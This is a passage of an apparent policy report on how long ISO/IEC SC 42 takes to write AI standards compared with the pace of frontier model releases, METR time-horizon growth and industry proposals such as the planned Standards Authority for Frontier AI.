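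Participation is uneven, even though SC 42 had 45 participating and 25 observing members by the time of the study. Besides the shortage of money and time that the ITU describes, newcomers have to learn the process, and one interviewee estimated that they need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with it. Members from the Global South often abstained from votes, while some large technology companies placed experts in several national committees, which lets one firm influence several votes.

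The last problem is speed. Interviewees put ISO's development time at 18 to 36 months, the same range the ITU gives. ISO has faster procedures, but interviewees considered them still slow compared with AI development and more open to capture by companies.

Attempts to fix the third problem made the fourth one worse. Some interviewees reported that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because many new participants could not attend consistently and their replacements reopened points on which the committee had nearly reached consensus. Some newcomers also misunderstood the procedure. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, together with better training. The grants might ease both problems, since the disruption came largely from turnover, but the study did not test this.

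### Standards and specifications

Roberts and Ziosi distinguish between a standard, which gives guidance on rules and processes, and a specification, which sets detailed technical requirements. For a traditional product, one document can be both. A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container using only a standard that gives its dimensions and performance. A standard for language models can call for developers to evaluate a model before release, but somebody must still choose the questions, the scoring method and the test conditions. Some of a model's properties may also emerge only after people start using it.

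Their "specification" is broader than an ISO Technical Specification, which a committee must still vote on. Any competent organisation, including a consortium or a government institute, could write the kind they mean.

Suppose a treaty requires developers to test a model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. An ISO standard could specify when the developer must test, how independent the testers must be, what records they must keep and who receives the results. A separate specification would contain the tasks and the rules for running them. If a new kind of model made those tasks too easy, its maintainers could replace them without changing the standard. In the earlier sum, this would reduce the drafting time *S* for the part of the rule with the shortest *M*. The recognition time *R* would shrink only if the treaty accepted each new version of the specification automatically.

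Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first was to let newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost out to those of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They rejected the comparison because internet protocols are interoperability standards, which firms adopt for their own benefit, whereas safety standards need outside pressure. Governments already rely on the formal bodies and their certification schemes for that pressure. The second alternative was to speed up the formal bodies, but Roberts and Ziosi thought this could weaken the consensus procedure and still leave ISO far behind the consortia.

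They preferred to have standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" (well-established) issues, mainly through process and management standards, while more agile organisations handled "leading-edge" issues and acted as partners that fill in the detail. They noted that ISO had been moving away from the leading edge since the 1990s.

### The organisations that could write the tests

Roberts and Ziosi describe the quicker organisations as more agile than ISO, but they give no development times for them, so the claim rests on their interviewees' impressions. The organisations' output is easier to establish than the time it took to produce.

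- MLCommons is a non-profit engineering consortium. It began with benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software (MLPerf) and later added one for safety (AILuminate). It can revise a benchmark without the ballots of national bodies.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. It published a brief on the components of companies' safety frameworks in November 2024 and a technical report on assessing frontier capabilities in 2025. These are descriptions of good practice, and the forum's members are the companies that would follow them.
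- AI safety and security institutes write tests too. In 2025 the British institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether an AI system could copy itself without human help, and published guidance on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a pilot project on "zero drafts". NIST collects views from a wide group, writes a preliminary text and passes it to a standards body as a starting point. This could shorten the drafting and bring in people who cannot attend committee meetings. The standards body must still take the text through its own stages, and some civil-society interviewees doubted that commenting on a draft would give them real influence.

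The first three can publish a test on their own authority. A zero draft still has to pass through a formal body. It is meant to speed up that process, but its effect on total development time remains unclear.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026 the largest developers were planning their own standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (2026) described talks between the three companies on 13 September. Two days later OpenAI confirmed that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by 24 September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a hoped-for launch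 at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

SAFA would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners were still debating whether it should also test models itself. Some thought that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

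The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House told the companies to reach a consensus within the industry first. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

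By early December no reliable report of a launch had appeared. The target date had not passed, so the companies had not necessarily dropped the plan. But nearly three months had gone by since the first report, longer than the roughly seven weeks that the median leading model held the top place. The time taken to set up a body shows little about how fast it will write tests, because setup is a one-off task. It does mean that a treaty could not count on SAFA from the first day.

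Other commitments to common standards came sooner. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reported that on 29 September the three companies, with Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord under which they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

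Roberts and Ziosi would put this kind of detail in a specification, and OpenAI proposed it only eight days after its chief scientist called for shared measures. But it is still one company's proposal, and the threshold would also determine how much risk the public has to accept.

### Companies writing their own tests

A developer that helps write a test benefits from one that its own models pass and its competitors find expensive. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, raised a similar concern about AI safety legislation in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks the leading companies' safety fears are often sincere, but that their commercial position is vulnerable. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best freely downloadable models were only a little over four months behind the leading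 closed American ones.

The plans for SAFA have drawn the same objection. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 describes worries that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say in the standards. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating, but its membership rules were still undecided. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such bodies solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution to respond to public concern.

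Cooperation between competitors carries a legal risk too. The Center for AI Safety notes a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the US government would need to grant a narrow waiver for safety discussions. If lawyers have to clear each joint decision, an industry body may move more slowly than its planners expect.

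Supporters of the division of labour can reply that large companies already have considerable influence in ISO, and that outsiders can at least criticise a published test. Governments could also control who writes and runs the tests. Amodei called on 30 November for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is a better safeguard than self-regulation, but it depends on a capable agency, and a treaty meant to last for decades would need a stable one. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

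### Overlapping bodies and their links to ISO

More organisations mean more expertise, but also more rules that may conflict. Roberts and Ziosi warn of forum shopping, in which a company or state chooses whichever body suits it. Different groups already back different commitments. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call" to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A treaty could resolve such conflicts by naming one source for each test. But China would probably hesitate to accept tests from a body run by three American companies, so the choice of source would itself have to be negotiated.

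Roberts and Ziosi answer that formal bodies should form partnerships with faster organizations, so that the detailed tests fit under a common standard. These links were patchy when they wrote. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, another consortium, had liaisons with the ISO and IEC committees for AI, but the safety institutes' ties appeared weak. OpenAI was among the companies largely absent from the formal bodies, though it has since said it takes part in SC 42.

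MLCommons reports that two standards in the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI cite its benchmarks. It is contributing to a third, on what makes a benchmark useful, and is also working on guidance for applying ISO/IEC 42001. The two standards cite the benchmarks only as examples of standardised testing, so a firm can follow either one without using them. Still, they show that a slow-changing standard can point to a test that its owner updates separately.

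It is harder to say when a matter has settled. Engineers had well-researched ways of reducing bias in systems that sort people or things into categories, but many of those methods apply poorly to the language models that came later. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias, in 2024, well after ChatGPT had become widely known, yet it does not focus on language models. Roberts and Ziosi therefore favour process and management standards, which hold up better through such changes. On that narrower reading, standards bodies would keep to management standards like ISO/IEC 42001, and most of the measurements needed for a treaty on frontier models would have to come from elsewhere.

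## How long AI standards have taken

Roberts and Ziosi would leave terminology and management standards to the formal bodies because practice in those areas has largely settled. Even these standards have been slow to develop. The median development time was 40 months for the five SC 42 International Standards whose dates allow a reasonable estimate, and four of the five took longer than the 18 to 36 months usually estimated.

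### When the clock starts

ISO records a project's approval and its entry in the committee's work programme as separate steps, and measures development time from approval. ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on AI risk management, reached both steps on 6 June 2019, according to the copy of ISO's project page in Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*.

For some other standards, the start date comes from a national body. DIN's *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 9 August 2022 as the start date for ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems. DIN appears to use the same starting point as ISO, since DIN and ISO/IEC (2025) both give 11 March 2025 for ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001. That is the day the project entered SC 42's programme.

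Due dates provide another check on start dates. ISO/IEC 42005 was due on 9 August 2025, exactly three years after DIN's start date, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). ISO/IEC 42001 started on 26 August 2020 and was also due three years later, on 26 August 2023. Its project plan was approved shortly after the start, in October 2020. ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, was due on 19 August 2023, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). If it also had three years, it was approved on 19 August 2020. That fits ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020), which dates from that September and lists the standard among the new projects.

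If the preliminary stage is counted, starting with the advisory group of October 2019, ISO/IEC 42001 took about 50 months instead of 40. The longer figure is closer to the wait that the parties to a treaty would experience, but it is hard to measure consistently because one preliminary item can lead to several projects. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, describes an example from the SC 42 working group on trustworthiness, which he leads. A preliminary item on human oversight of AI had already produced the project for ISO/IEC 42105, and the group kept the item open to prepare another, so its months cannot be clearly divided between the two.

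### Ten documents and their dates

The table rounds durations to the nearest month. Where the publication date is known only to within a period, it gives the shortest and longest possible durations.

| Document | Subject | Type | Project approved | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Concepts and terminology | International Standard | No date found | 19 July 2022 | Unknown |
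| ISO/IEC 23053 | Framework for machine-learning systems | International Standard | No date found | 2022 | Unknown |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | International Standard | 6 June 2019 | February 2023 | 44 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life cycle processes | International Standard | 19 August 2020 (inferred) | 20 December 2023 | 40 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | International Standard | 26 August 2020 | 18 December 2023 | 40 |
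| ISO/IEC 12792 | Transparency | International Standard | 15 February 2022 | Between September 2025 and June 2026 | 43–52 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | International Standard | 9 August 2022 | 28 May 2025 | 34 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certification bodies | International Standard | No date found | Between October 2024 and September 2025 | Unknown |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Technical Specification | 14 February 2022 | Late 2024 | 32–35 |
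| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety | Technical Report | By September 2020 | 2024 | At least 39 |

The range for ISO/IEC 12792 comes from two sources. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists the eight documents published in the year to September 2025, and ISO/IEC 12792 is not among them. By 22 June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it as published.

The table has no dates for three IEEE standards that belong in the comparison: IEEE 7000 on ethical concerns in system design, 7001 on transparency and 7003 on algorithmic bias. The figures therefore do not show whether the IEEE works faster than ISO and IEC.

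The five International Standards with a duration figure took from 34 to at least 44 months. Including ISO/IEC 22989 would probably extend that range. The Japanese Standards Association (2019) links it to a working group that SC 42 set up in April 2018. If the project began then, it took about 51 months, and the median would rise to about 42 months. There are too few documents of other types to calculate a median. The one Technical Specification took almost three years, and only a minimum is known for the one Technical Report.

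ISO and IEC committees plan a project for 18, 24 or 36 months. Four of the five International Standards have a known limit, in each case 36 months:

- ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 5338 each missed it by about four months.
- ISO/IEC 12792 missed it by at least seven.
- ISO/IEC 42005 came out about ten weeks early.

The 18 to 36 months that people in the field usually quote is therefore closer to the planned development time than to the actual one. Cihon's estimate of no more than four years has been more accurate, although ISO/IEC 12792 and ISO/IEC 22989 may have taken longer.

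Much of the time passes before the enquiry vote, which includes countries outside the committee. ISO/IEC 42001 took 26 months to reach its enquiry draft and about 13 more to reach publication. ISO/IEC 23894 reached its enquiry draft after about 32 of its 44 months, going by the draft date in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023). If the committee takes two years to agree on a text, using a lighter type of document that skips the enquiry vote can't bring the total down to a few months.

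### Projects that have not finished

The table makes SC 42 look faster than it is because it includes only published documents. It omits cancelled projects and those still unfinished, so the slowest projects are the most likely to be missing.

Following every project that began at about the same time can reduce this bias. Filip gives approval dates for four projects that the trustworthiness group started between May and September 2023. By June 2026, 34 to 38 months later, the group had published none of them.

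| Project | Approved | Limit known in October 2024 | Stage on 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 42106, benchmarking of AI quality | 4 May 2023 | 4 May 2025 | Awaiting publication |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | 20 August 2023 | 20 August 2026 | Final draft registered for approval |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, robustness of neural networks | 21 August 2023 | 21 August 2026 | Enquiry vote closed |
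| ISO/IEC TS 22443, societal and ethical concerns | 5 September 2023 | 5 September 2025 | Final draft registered for approval |

The two lighter documents had already missed their limits, the Technical Report by more than a year. The other two had about two months left, and ISO/IEC 42105 was closer to finishing. The median for the four will be at least 34 months. A separate Technical Report on synthetic data had an even slower start. SC 42 approved it in April 2023, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, and it was still at the committee stage in June 2026.

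Proposals can also disappear from the record. In May 2023 SC 42 opened a ballot on a proposed International Standard, numbered 42104, for addressing the societal concerns that AI raises (ISO/IEC, 2023). The June 2026 catalogue does not list that number. Technical Specification 22443, which covers the same subject, joined the programme in September 2023, so the work continued as a lighter type of document. Counting from its approval leaves out the months SC 42 spent on the earlier proposal. Because the catalogue lists only current projects, it cannot be used to count the others that the committee has dropped.

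### Revisions and amendments

The first table includes only first editions. Revisions start from a text the committee has already agreed on, so including them would probably lower the median and make SC 42 look faster at writing new standards. For a treaty that already cites a standard, however, the time a revision takes is more useful.

The available examples don't suggest that revising a standard is much faster than writing a new one. ISO/IEC 22989 came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and SC 42 added an amendment covering generative AI to its programme on 27 October 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). The committee changed the amendment's timetable in April 2024. By June 2026 national bodies had finished voting on the draft, but ISO and IEC had still not published it. The amendment had then been in progress for 32 months, compared with 34 months from start to publication for ISO/IEC 42005,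 a new standard. ISO/IEC 22989 is important because drafters use its definitions in other AI standards.

SC 42 has updated at least one document more quickly. It published a collection of AI use cases as a Technical Report in 2021 and a second edition in 2024, and it is working on a third. A collection of examples is easier to extend than a set of requirements, because a new example rarely forces the committee to renegotiate an old one.

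### Postponements in October 2024

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 gave several projects more time at its October 2024 meeting in Versailles (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

One of them was the second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, which sets out the qualities used to judge an AI system. The revision was meant to update references to other software standards and add a model for AI services. SC 42 had approved it in March 2024 with a 24-month limit. Filip thought this was still feasible if the group produced a committee draft by the end of the year, but he called the situation complex and suggested considering a longer limit. The committee extended the limit to 36 months despite an objection from the United Kingdom. The planned publication date moved from 31 August 2025 to 1 September 2026.

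The time limit for developing ISO/IEC 25029, on AI-enhanced nudging (the use of AI to steer people's choices), went from 18 months to 36. Its planned publication date moved by almost 15 months, from 31 January 2026 to 20 April 2027. The original limit was presumably short because the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, where the project came from, had already worked on it. But the text needed major changes once the international group began work. Filip also mentions difficult comments from the approval ballot, the need to move a draft by hand from the European drafting system to ISO's, and incorrect information about who the editor was.

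Other projects ran into more ordinary trouble:

- The group working on ISO/IEC 24029-3 cancelled two meetings because nobody had sent in contributions. SC 42 had already moved it to 36 months by a ballot between meetings.
- Administrative problems with the committee draft cost ISO/IEC 12792 about two months.
- ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explaining the output of AI systems, had received a nine-month extension to 10 November 2024. A month before that date its final ballot had not begun, because of editorial problems and the work of carrying out agreed changes.
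- ISO/IEC TR 18988, on AI in health informatics, moved to 36 months despite Japan's objection, with publication planned for 26 April 2026. It missed the new date too. In June 2026 its final draft was still waiting for approval.

ISO/IEC 25059 and ISO/IEC 25029 were keeping more closely to their new timetables. By June 2026 the enquiry vote on the first had closed and the vote on the second was open. The committee had extended the time limit, so neither project was late any longer.

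The share of standards that finish on time is a poor measure of speed, because committees can extend their deadlines. ISO/IEC TS 12791, which gives guidance on bias, counts as on time, but SC 42 had extended its limit to 36 months so that CEN and CENELEC could take part in a second final ballot. That ballot passed with 28 votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions, and the document was published before the new limit of 14 February 2025. It still took about as long as the impact assessment standard, which had to go through the full procedure.

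### Output since 2020

SC 42's total output has grown quickly. The figures for December 2020 come from ISO, and the later ones come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024), its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), the 2025 plan and ISO's catalogue.

| Date | Published | Under development |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 | 22 |
| October 2023 | 20 | 39 |
| September 2024 | 32 | 44 |
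| September 2025 | 40 | 61 |
| June 2026 | 43 | 49 |

Some of these numbers need correcting before they can be used to judge SC 42's speed, because much of the early total came from work that began elsewhere. SC 42 took over a big data programme from another JTC 1 group in May 2018, and five documents from that programme are still in the catalogue. They probably made up most of the six documents published by the end of 2020.

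The fall from 61 projects to 49 may be partly due to a difference in counting, because the committee's count of active projects probably includes preliminary items, which the catalogue leaves out. The June 2026 total of published documents excludes a withdrawn edition that the earlier totals seem to include, so the total rose by only three after September 2025 even though four new documents appeared.

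With that adjustment, SC 42 published 12 documents in the year to September 2024, eight in the following year and four in the nine months after that. The rate fell even though the committee had gained members and projects. A few years are too few to show a lasting decline, since documents started together tend to finish together. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 5338, for example, appeared within two days of each other.

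### Many short documents

A rising rate of publication would not show that standards were taking less time, because a committee can publish more by starting more projects. Suppose a committee starts one project every month and each takes 40 months. After the first 40 months, it will publish one document a month. If it started two projects a month, it would eventually publish twice as many documents, but each would still take 40 months.

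Splitting a subject into parts also raises the count. The catalogue lists SC 42's series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259, as six standards. SC 42 had begun the series by September 2020. Parts 1, 3 and 4 came out in the year to September 2024, parts 2 and 5 in the following year, and part 6 later still. The whole series took more than five years, although SC 42 may have added some parts after the start. The committee is now publishing its work on testing AI in parts too.

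Lighter documents also make up more than half of current work. Of the 49 projects in the June 2026 catalogue, 18 are Technical Specifications and eight are Technical Reports. These lighter documents haven't reliably been quicker to produce than full standards. The Technical Report on functional safety took at least 39 months, and the one on benchmarking was still unpublished after 38.

A standard's length is also a poor guide to how long it takes to develop. ISO/IEC 23894 has only 26 pages but took 44 months, longer than ISO/IEC 42001 took. A competent group can write 26 pages in a few weeks, so most of the time must have gone on other things, such as agreeing on the content and waiting for the committee's next steps.

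Work on several of the documents that would be most useful in a treaty on frontier models began only recently. In June 2026 the planned specification on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, was still at the preparatory stage, and the guidance on risks from generative AI was out for comment in the committee. ISO/IEC 25870, which would standardise the data that organisations report after an AI incident, joined the programme between October 2024 and September 2025. If it takes the median 40 months, it will be published between early 2028 and early 2029.

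## How many frontier models appear while a standard is written

Nine companies released at least 30 AI models between 27 January and 16 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's table of releases. At that pace, well over 200 models would come out during a 36-month standards project, and about 260 during the 40 months that SC 42's International Standards have typically taken. Many of these models are smaller or cheaper versions of others, so the total is a poor measure of how far the technology moves. Counting only new generations would be more useful, but that count ranges from one or two to more than 20, depending on how a generation is defined.

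### New leaders and new version numbers

One option is to count a new generation each time a new model takes the top place on Epoch AI's index. The median leader holds that place for about seven weeks, so about 22 models would lead during a 36-month project and about 25 during a 40-month one. The average is also about seven weeks, based on 17 changes of leader in the 28 months to June 2026, so a few unusually long leads are not distorting the estimate.

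This assumes that the recent rate continues, but the rate was much lower a few years ago. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. If a standards project had been approved that month, the leading model would not have changed during the project's first year, but would have changed about 15 times over the next two.

Frequent changes of leader can also come from small gains. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the gains between leaders have shrunk as competition has increased. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rise that could come from a few releases with large gains or many with small ones. In October 2025, for example, GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 with a score of 150.5 against 150.0, though the margin of error around each score was 9 or 10 points wide.

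A stricter count would include a new leader only if its whole margin of error lies above that of an earlier leader. After GPT-5 in August 2025, the first model to qualify was GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, eight and a half months later. At that pace, about four generations would appear during a 36-month project. A later Epoch AI table has narrower margins, and in that table OpenAI's o3 qualifies four months after its predecessor o1, a pace that would give nine generations. Both counts are rough because each is based on a single pair of models.

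Another option is to count only whole-number versions. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and steps that far apart would give one or two generations per project. But companies choose these numbers themselves, and a single step can be large. Epoch AI found large benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it had to use different benchmarks for each comparison because the relevant ones had changed. Benchmarks written into a standard could therefore be out of use after one such step.

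### Doublings of METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of task a model can handle. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is one half. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

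*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The rate depends on the starting year. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 131 days for models since 2023. A later results file, which Poleg charts on the website *Old/New*, gives 188 and 129 days. *METR Time Horizons* gives about three and a half months for models since 2024, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) uses four months.

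| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 5.6 | 48 times |
| 131 days | 8.4 | 330 times |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times |
| 3.5 months | 10.3 | About 1,250 times |

If models could complete one-hour tasks half the time when a committee began work, the first row implies that by publication they could do the same with 48-hour tasks, just over a normal working week. The second row implies 330-hour tasks, or about two months of full-time work. The difference comes entirely from the choice of starting year.

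All four rows are extrapolations, and METR's test suite no longer covers the range they describe. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest.

The uncertainty was large even below that ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 131 days, the frontier would take about 16 months to go from the bottom of that interval to the top.

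Eight doublings also can't be treated as eight equal generations, because some take much more improvement than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

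METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that METR's benchmark exaggerates what models do at work. It cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

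Other evidence suggests that the pace has increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unpublished company data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier sped up by that much, a 36-month project would span as much progress as a six-year project at the earlier pace. But the estimate covers one company and relies on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify the estimate.

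### The models released while SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 started the ISO/IEC 42001 project in August 2020, about three months after OpenAI presented GPT-3. The main releases before publication on 18 December 2023 were:

- GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, in March 2022
- ChatGPT, in November 2022
- GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude, in March 2023
- Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, in July 2023
- a new version of GPT-4, in November 2023
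- Google's Gemini, on 6 December 2023

Most of these models came out after the committee had settled the bulk of the text. The enquiry draft was ready in about October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. The committee therefore had some opportunity to respond to ChatGPT through the comments on that draft, but much less for the models of late 2023.

How much frontier models improved over this period depends on the measure. On METR's original scale, the 50% time horizon rose from about 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4, or roughly five doublings. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 stayed in the lead for the last nine months of the project.

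The lead changed many more times during later projects. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, took six months less than ISO/IEC 42001. But if the lead changed every seven weeks, the index would have had about nine new leaders between February 2024 and the standard's publication in May 2025.

### From ChatGPT to a standard for testing generative AI

Another comparison is how long a committee takes to respond to a new kind of system. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, made generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, familiar to the public. The ITU's recommendation on benchmarking foundation models followed in March 2025, a little over two years later. ISO and IEC have taken longer.

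ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is a planned standard for testing generative AI. It would set out ways to assess the quality, including the safety, of systems that take a text prompt and reply in text. Singapore proposed it, building on its domestic testing toolkit. When SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026, Ler (2026), in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*, reported the claim that it would be the first international standard of its kind. At the meeting's opening, Ng Cher Pong, head of the country's media and technology regulator, called for standards to keep pace with AI development. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) described it that week as a proposed standard.

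SC 42 had already accepted the project. National bodies finished voting on the proposal on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025, more than 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026 ISO still had the project at stage 20.00, the first step of the preparatory stage, and the working group had a draft.

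If it takes as long as ISO/IEC TS 12791, the Technical Specification on bias, it will come out between May and August 2028, about five and a half years after ChatGPT. It could take longer because it builds on two other unfinished documents, ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language-processing systems and the specification on red teaming.

Other work on generative AI also began late. The ballot on ISO/IEC 25590, a proposed standard for the quality of generative AI output, opened on 11 November 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590*. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) still described guidance on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning as a proposal on 24 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release.

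Commercial testing has started without an international standard. In October 2026 BSI, the British standards body, launched a service that tests applications built on language models for correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity, among other things, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Testers may use different methods, and a main purpose of ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is to remove such differences.

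SC 42 responded faster on terminology. Eleven months after ChatGPT's release, it added to its programme the generative-AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989. A draft from ISO/IEC (2025) adds definitions of terms such as "AI model" and "generative artificial intelligence". By June 2026, that amendment and a matching one to ISO/IEC 23053, the framework for machine-learning systems, were both at stage 40.60, meaning the enquiry votes had closed. All 17 changes of leader on Epoch AI's index, counted without extrapolation, took place while the committee was working on the ISO/IEC 22989 amendment. SC 42 had also registered a second amendment to each standard before publishing the first, according to ISO's catalogue.

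### Which clauses a new model affects

A new model does not affect every clause of a standard, so counting models does not measure how much of the standard is out of date. The draft amendment defines "AI model" simply as a model used in an AI system, and seventeen new leading models need not have changed that meaning. The June 2026 catalogue also lists no revision of ISO/IEC 42001, whose management requirements do not depend on a particular model. The lack of a revision is weak evidence that the text still works, since its usual five-year review was not due until 2028.

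Clauses that specify tests are more likely to become outdated while a standard is being written. METR published its enlarged task suite on 29 January 2026 and added the warning about the suite's upper limit on 8 May, just over three months later. It released the longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months after the warning, even though it can change its tests without a vote by national bodies.

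Parts of a single standard can become outdated at different speeds. The advice in ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 on documenting results could still apply to a model that operates other software on a user's behalf, but its methods for judging text replies would probably miss much of what such a model does. The release of one such model could matter more to the standard than several changes in which model ranks first.

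## Why agreement by consensus takes years

Ballots, translation and publication take about 13 months of a three-year standards project. Most of the remaining time goes to drafting and reaching agreement, which volunteers do part-time between a few meetings a year. Commercial disputes can lengthen the process. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, estimated that growing commercial interest added about eight months to the development of a typical standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

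### Ballots, translation and publication

An ISO planning chart gives a 36-month project 23 months for drafting, including any committee draft, and the last 13 months for preparing the document, translating it, holding the enquiry vote, answering comments and publishing. A 24-month project has the same final 13 months, so a committee that chooses the shorter timetable has only 11 months for drafting. On the same basis, an 18-month project would have about five.

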